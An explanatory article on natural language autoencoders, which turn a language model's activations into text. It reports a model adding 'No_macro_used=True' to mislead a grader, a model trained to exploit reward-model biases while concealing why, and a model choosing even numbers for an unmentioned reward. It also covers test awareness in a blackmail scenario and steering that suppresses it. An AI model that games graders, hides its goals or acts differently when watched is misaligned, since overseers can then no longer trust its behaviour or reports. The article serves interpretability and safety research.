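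Neither copy can perform its task at the start, because the original model never received its own activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stopped. Before reinforcement learning began, the verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

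The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. A reconstructor that always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The preparation usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method found a false belief that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. It seemed fixed on the idea that the user's native language was Russian. They guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies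 left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The training does not reward descriptions for being true. If the verbaliser wrote "eggs" whenever an activation represented diamonds, and the reconstructor treated "eggs" as meaning diamonds, the reconstruction would be perfect but the description would mislead a human reader. In some early runs that skipped the preparation on summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising.

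Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this sort by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the verbaliser's exact wording carried little hidden information. But a consistent swap of eggs for diamonds would still be there after translation. The main protection against such a swap is that both models began with summaries in which words had their normal meanings.

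The more common problem is confabulation, or plausible but false detail. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. The NLA's claims about general themes were right more often than its claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

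Further training made the descriptions more informative on several tests, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Researchers can catch a false claim about the text by reading it, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model was thinking. Seeing the same claim in several descriptions is weaker evidence than it might seem, because one verbaliser could repeat a mistake when reading very similar activations.

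A description can also score highly while omitting an important fact. Suppose 1% of the variation in a predictor's activations comes from whether the vault's camera is faked, independently of everything else. A description that captured the other 99% and never mentioned the camera would score 0.99. Actual NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained, so their descriptions could easily omit a fact this important.

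True descriptions can also mislead. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception at the answer itself, but not at the words leading up to it. A separate method, which traces how a model's internal features influence its output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied mainly on that result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't been planning to deceive anyone.

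The website Neuronpedia now offers NLAs for two open models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the site's developers, Lin and Chanin (2026), call confabulation "a significant shortcoming". They have also asked other researchers for reliable tests that an NLA can't easily game.

### Finding a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective so that researchers could practise finding one. They trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a study by a supposed research group at Oxford. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The invented preferences included recipes with chocolate and answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why.

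The model's odd behaviour therefore came from a single goal, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. Explaining why it put chocolate in a recipe requires knowing both that goal and its beliefs about how reward models work. Someone who saw only the recipe might think the chocolate was there for taste.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could query the model and, in some runs, use other tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any of the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

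In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of its activations that mentioned known biases in reward models. This is a large improvement, but most investigations still failed. If runs were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, ten runs would give about a 72% chance of at least one correct report, but the developer would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

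The researchers also had an important advantage, because they trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already located a representation of reward-model bias. Output from NLAs trained on a later layer often included individual preferences but never the idea that connected them. A developer with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained the invented study. It is therefore unclear how much of its output came from those weights and how much from the activations, although either source would be good enough for an investigator.

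A plain text search did better when the agent could search the right data. Agents with access only to data from the model's first training stage often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. The NLA gave them no advantage. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and spent most of their time searching there. NLAs are most useful when no document states the objective so plainly, or when nobody knows where to look.

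### Suspicions the model didn't mention

Anthropic's researchers have also used NLAs to look for test awareness that a model doesn't put into words. One of the company's safety tests examines whether Claude will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

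To measure such suspicions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A second model checked the descriptions for references to a test, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions contained one. Two of the researchers also judged 186 descriptions and agreed with the second model on 97% of them.

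Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether it does destructive things while coding, although it did not mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. Some of the descriptions for SWE-bench named the benchmark, so they may show only that the model recognised a familiar format, not that it suspected someone was testing its honesty.

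A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so the figures are sensitive to small errors. If the checker wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found awareness in 4% of transcripts from real coding work at Anthropic and treated roughly that level as noise. Ten of their 16 tests exceeded 5%, and in seven of those the model had never mentioned a test.

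The method also misses suspicions. In the blackmail test, it found awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even when the researchers applied the NLA right next to a sentence in which the model said it suspected a test, the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion. So a low reading is poor evidence that a model has no suspicions.

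Researchers can't check these readings against what the model believes, but they can check whether the readings change when they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like ordinary requests. One chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The readings seem good enough to compare one test with another, but they don't give the probability that a model believes it is in a test.

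A researcher could also ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. This takes much less work and may be effective, but the question might lead the model to notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model could lie. An NLA starts as a copy of the same model, but it has less reason to lie because its training rewards it for describing the activation as fully as possible.

NLAs have also linked an unspoken thought to actual cheating. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for a longer series of commands. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model wrote nothing about this.

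### Changing the belief and watching the behaviour

An experiment can answer Powell's question of what difference a robot's beliefs make. If the engineers could change what QT-1 believed about the Master and leave everything else alone, they could see whether the beam moved. Probes and translators can show only that a belief accompanies good behaviour.

Researchers can change a language model's internal states by steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. With an NLA, they can choose the numbers by editing its description of an activation and passing both the original and the edited version through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gives the direction to steer in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and that Opus 4.6 normally finished with "rabbit". After they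 replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, the model's most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

Another experiment tested a belief that affected whether the model followed the user's request. The user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, then steered the model in the resulting direction at a single token of the prompt. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number, and the effect was larger than that of steering in a random direction.

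This is fairly direct evidence that obedience depended on what the model represented about the reward. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked merely by making the word "odd" more likely. The behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

The same approach can test whether a model behaves well only because it represents the situation as a test. In 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey used steering to suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its safety tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this work as its main example of interpretability research that helps with a present problem. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, drew the same lesson in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), explaining that simple steering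 had worked better than more complex methods, even though nobody had a full account of how the model worked inside.

Steering lets an evaluator estimate how the model would behave if it took the situation to be real. If p is again the share of tests that a model recognises, and b and u are its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't think it is in a test, its normal rate in tests is pb + (1 − p)u. If steering removed all test awareness and changed nothing else, the rate would become u, an increase of

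p(u − b).

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 6% of the rest. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 2%, which would rise to 6% if changing its internal states stopped it from recognising any tests. If the model had recognised only a few tests, the increase would be small however much its conduct depended on believing it was being tested. An unchanged rate is therefore reassuring only if the model had recognised many of the tests before the change.

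Steering may not remove all of a model's awareness that it is being tested, and it may change other things. For Opus 4.6, researchers found the direction by comparing activations from a prompt that told the model it was being tested with activations from a similar prompt that didn't. Such a direction could also include other differences between the prompts, such as general caution. If the model behaved worse after steering, it might have lost its caution rather than its belief that it was in a test. Comparing the result with steering along random directions shows that the chosen direction matters, but doesn't show which explanation is right.

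Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used steering to check their NLA. In six tests, the awareness the NLA measured rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. This shows that the NLA can read that direction, but it doesn't quite show that the direction is a belief, because the NLA could simply be reading the numbers the researchers had added. Better evidence comes from three safety tests in which the model's own remarks about being tested also became rarer as the researchers steered it harder away from test awareness.

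A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one because it can mean either that the behaviour doesn't depend on the belief or that the researchers edited the wrong place. When they replaced Opus 4.6's activation entirely with the one for the mouse, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had found the model planning its rhymes.

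### Concepts that people don't have

Both kinds of translator write in human language, which is a problem if a machine's important concepts have no human name. The verbaliser was first trained on Claude's guesses, in ordinary words, about what a language model would be thinking, and a penalty then kept it close to that style. If an activation represented something unfamiliar, the verbaliser could leave it out or use the nearest ordinary word, and a reader might not notice.

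A description can sometimes make up for a missing word. Someone from a tropical island could learn about snow from a description that mentions cold, white flakes and water. The reward for reconstruction also favours such descriptions, because a sentence scores better when it conveys more about the activation. This is an advantage over the reporters in the vault, which learned from people's answers and could score well by repeating people's mistakes. If a predictor represented a faked camera strongly enough, an NLA could score better by mentioning it, even when every human observer was fooled.

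But a description of an unfamiliar concept might not fit into the roughly 500 tokens that an NLA produces for each activation. It could also use familiar words in a way that only the reconstructor can decode. Paraphrasing would expose some of these codes, since replacing a word with an ordinary synonym would make the reconstruction less accurate. With current NLAs, paraphrasing reduces accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the descriptions convey most of their information through the ordinary meanings of words. This test can't detect information in the activation that the descriptions never captured.

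Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model represents some things in a form it can't put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves differently when its input contains a secret trigger, but it may be unable to describe the trigger even when tools that analyse its activations directly can find it. The researchers haven't seen this limit their own audits, but those audits looked for things that people could easily name, such as a grader or a test, and the hidden objective came from a document in English. No experiment of this kind has yet planted a concept that its investigators lacked, and it is hard to see how they would know if they had succeeded.

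### Use in practice

When Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026, the amount of computation they needed was a major obstacle. An NLA used about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Anthropic considered this impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training. Researchers had to choose which parts of a transcript to read, and could miss a thought that appeared only briefly.

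*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the written reasoning of Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is a less complete guide to their thinking than that of their predecessors, which has increased the need for tools that translate and change internal states. Investigations of recent security incidents have also often depended on what a model believed about its situation when it acted. For these reasons, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain every mechanism in a network and towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

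As of December 2026, one of the team's priorities is to monitor models for signs of misalignment that don't appear in the models' text. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.
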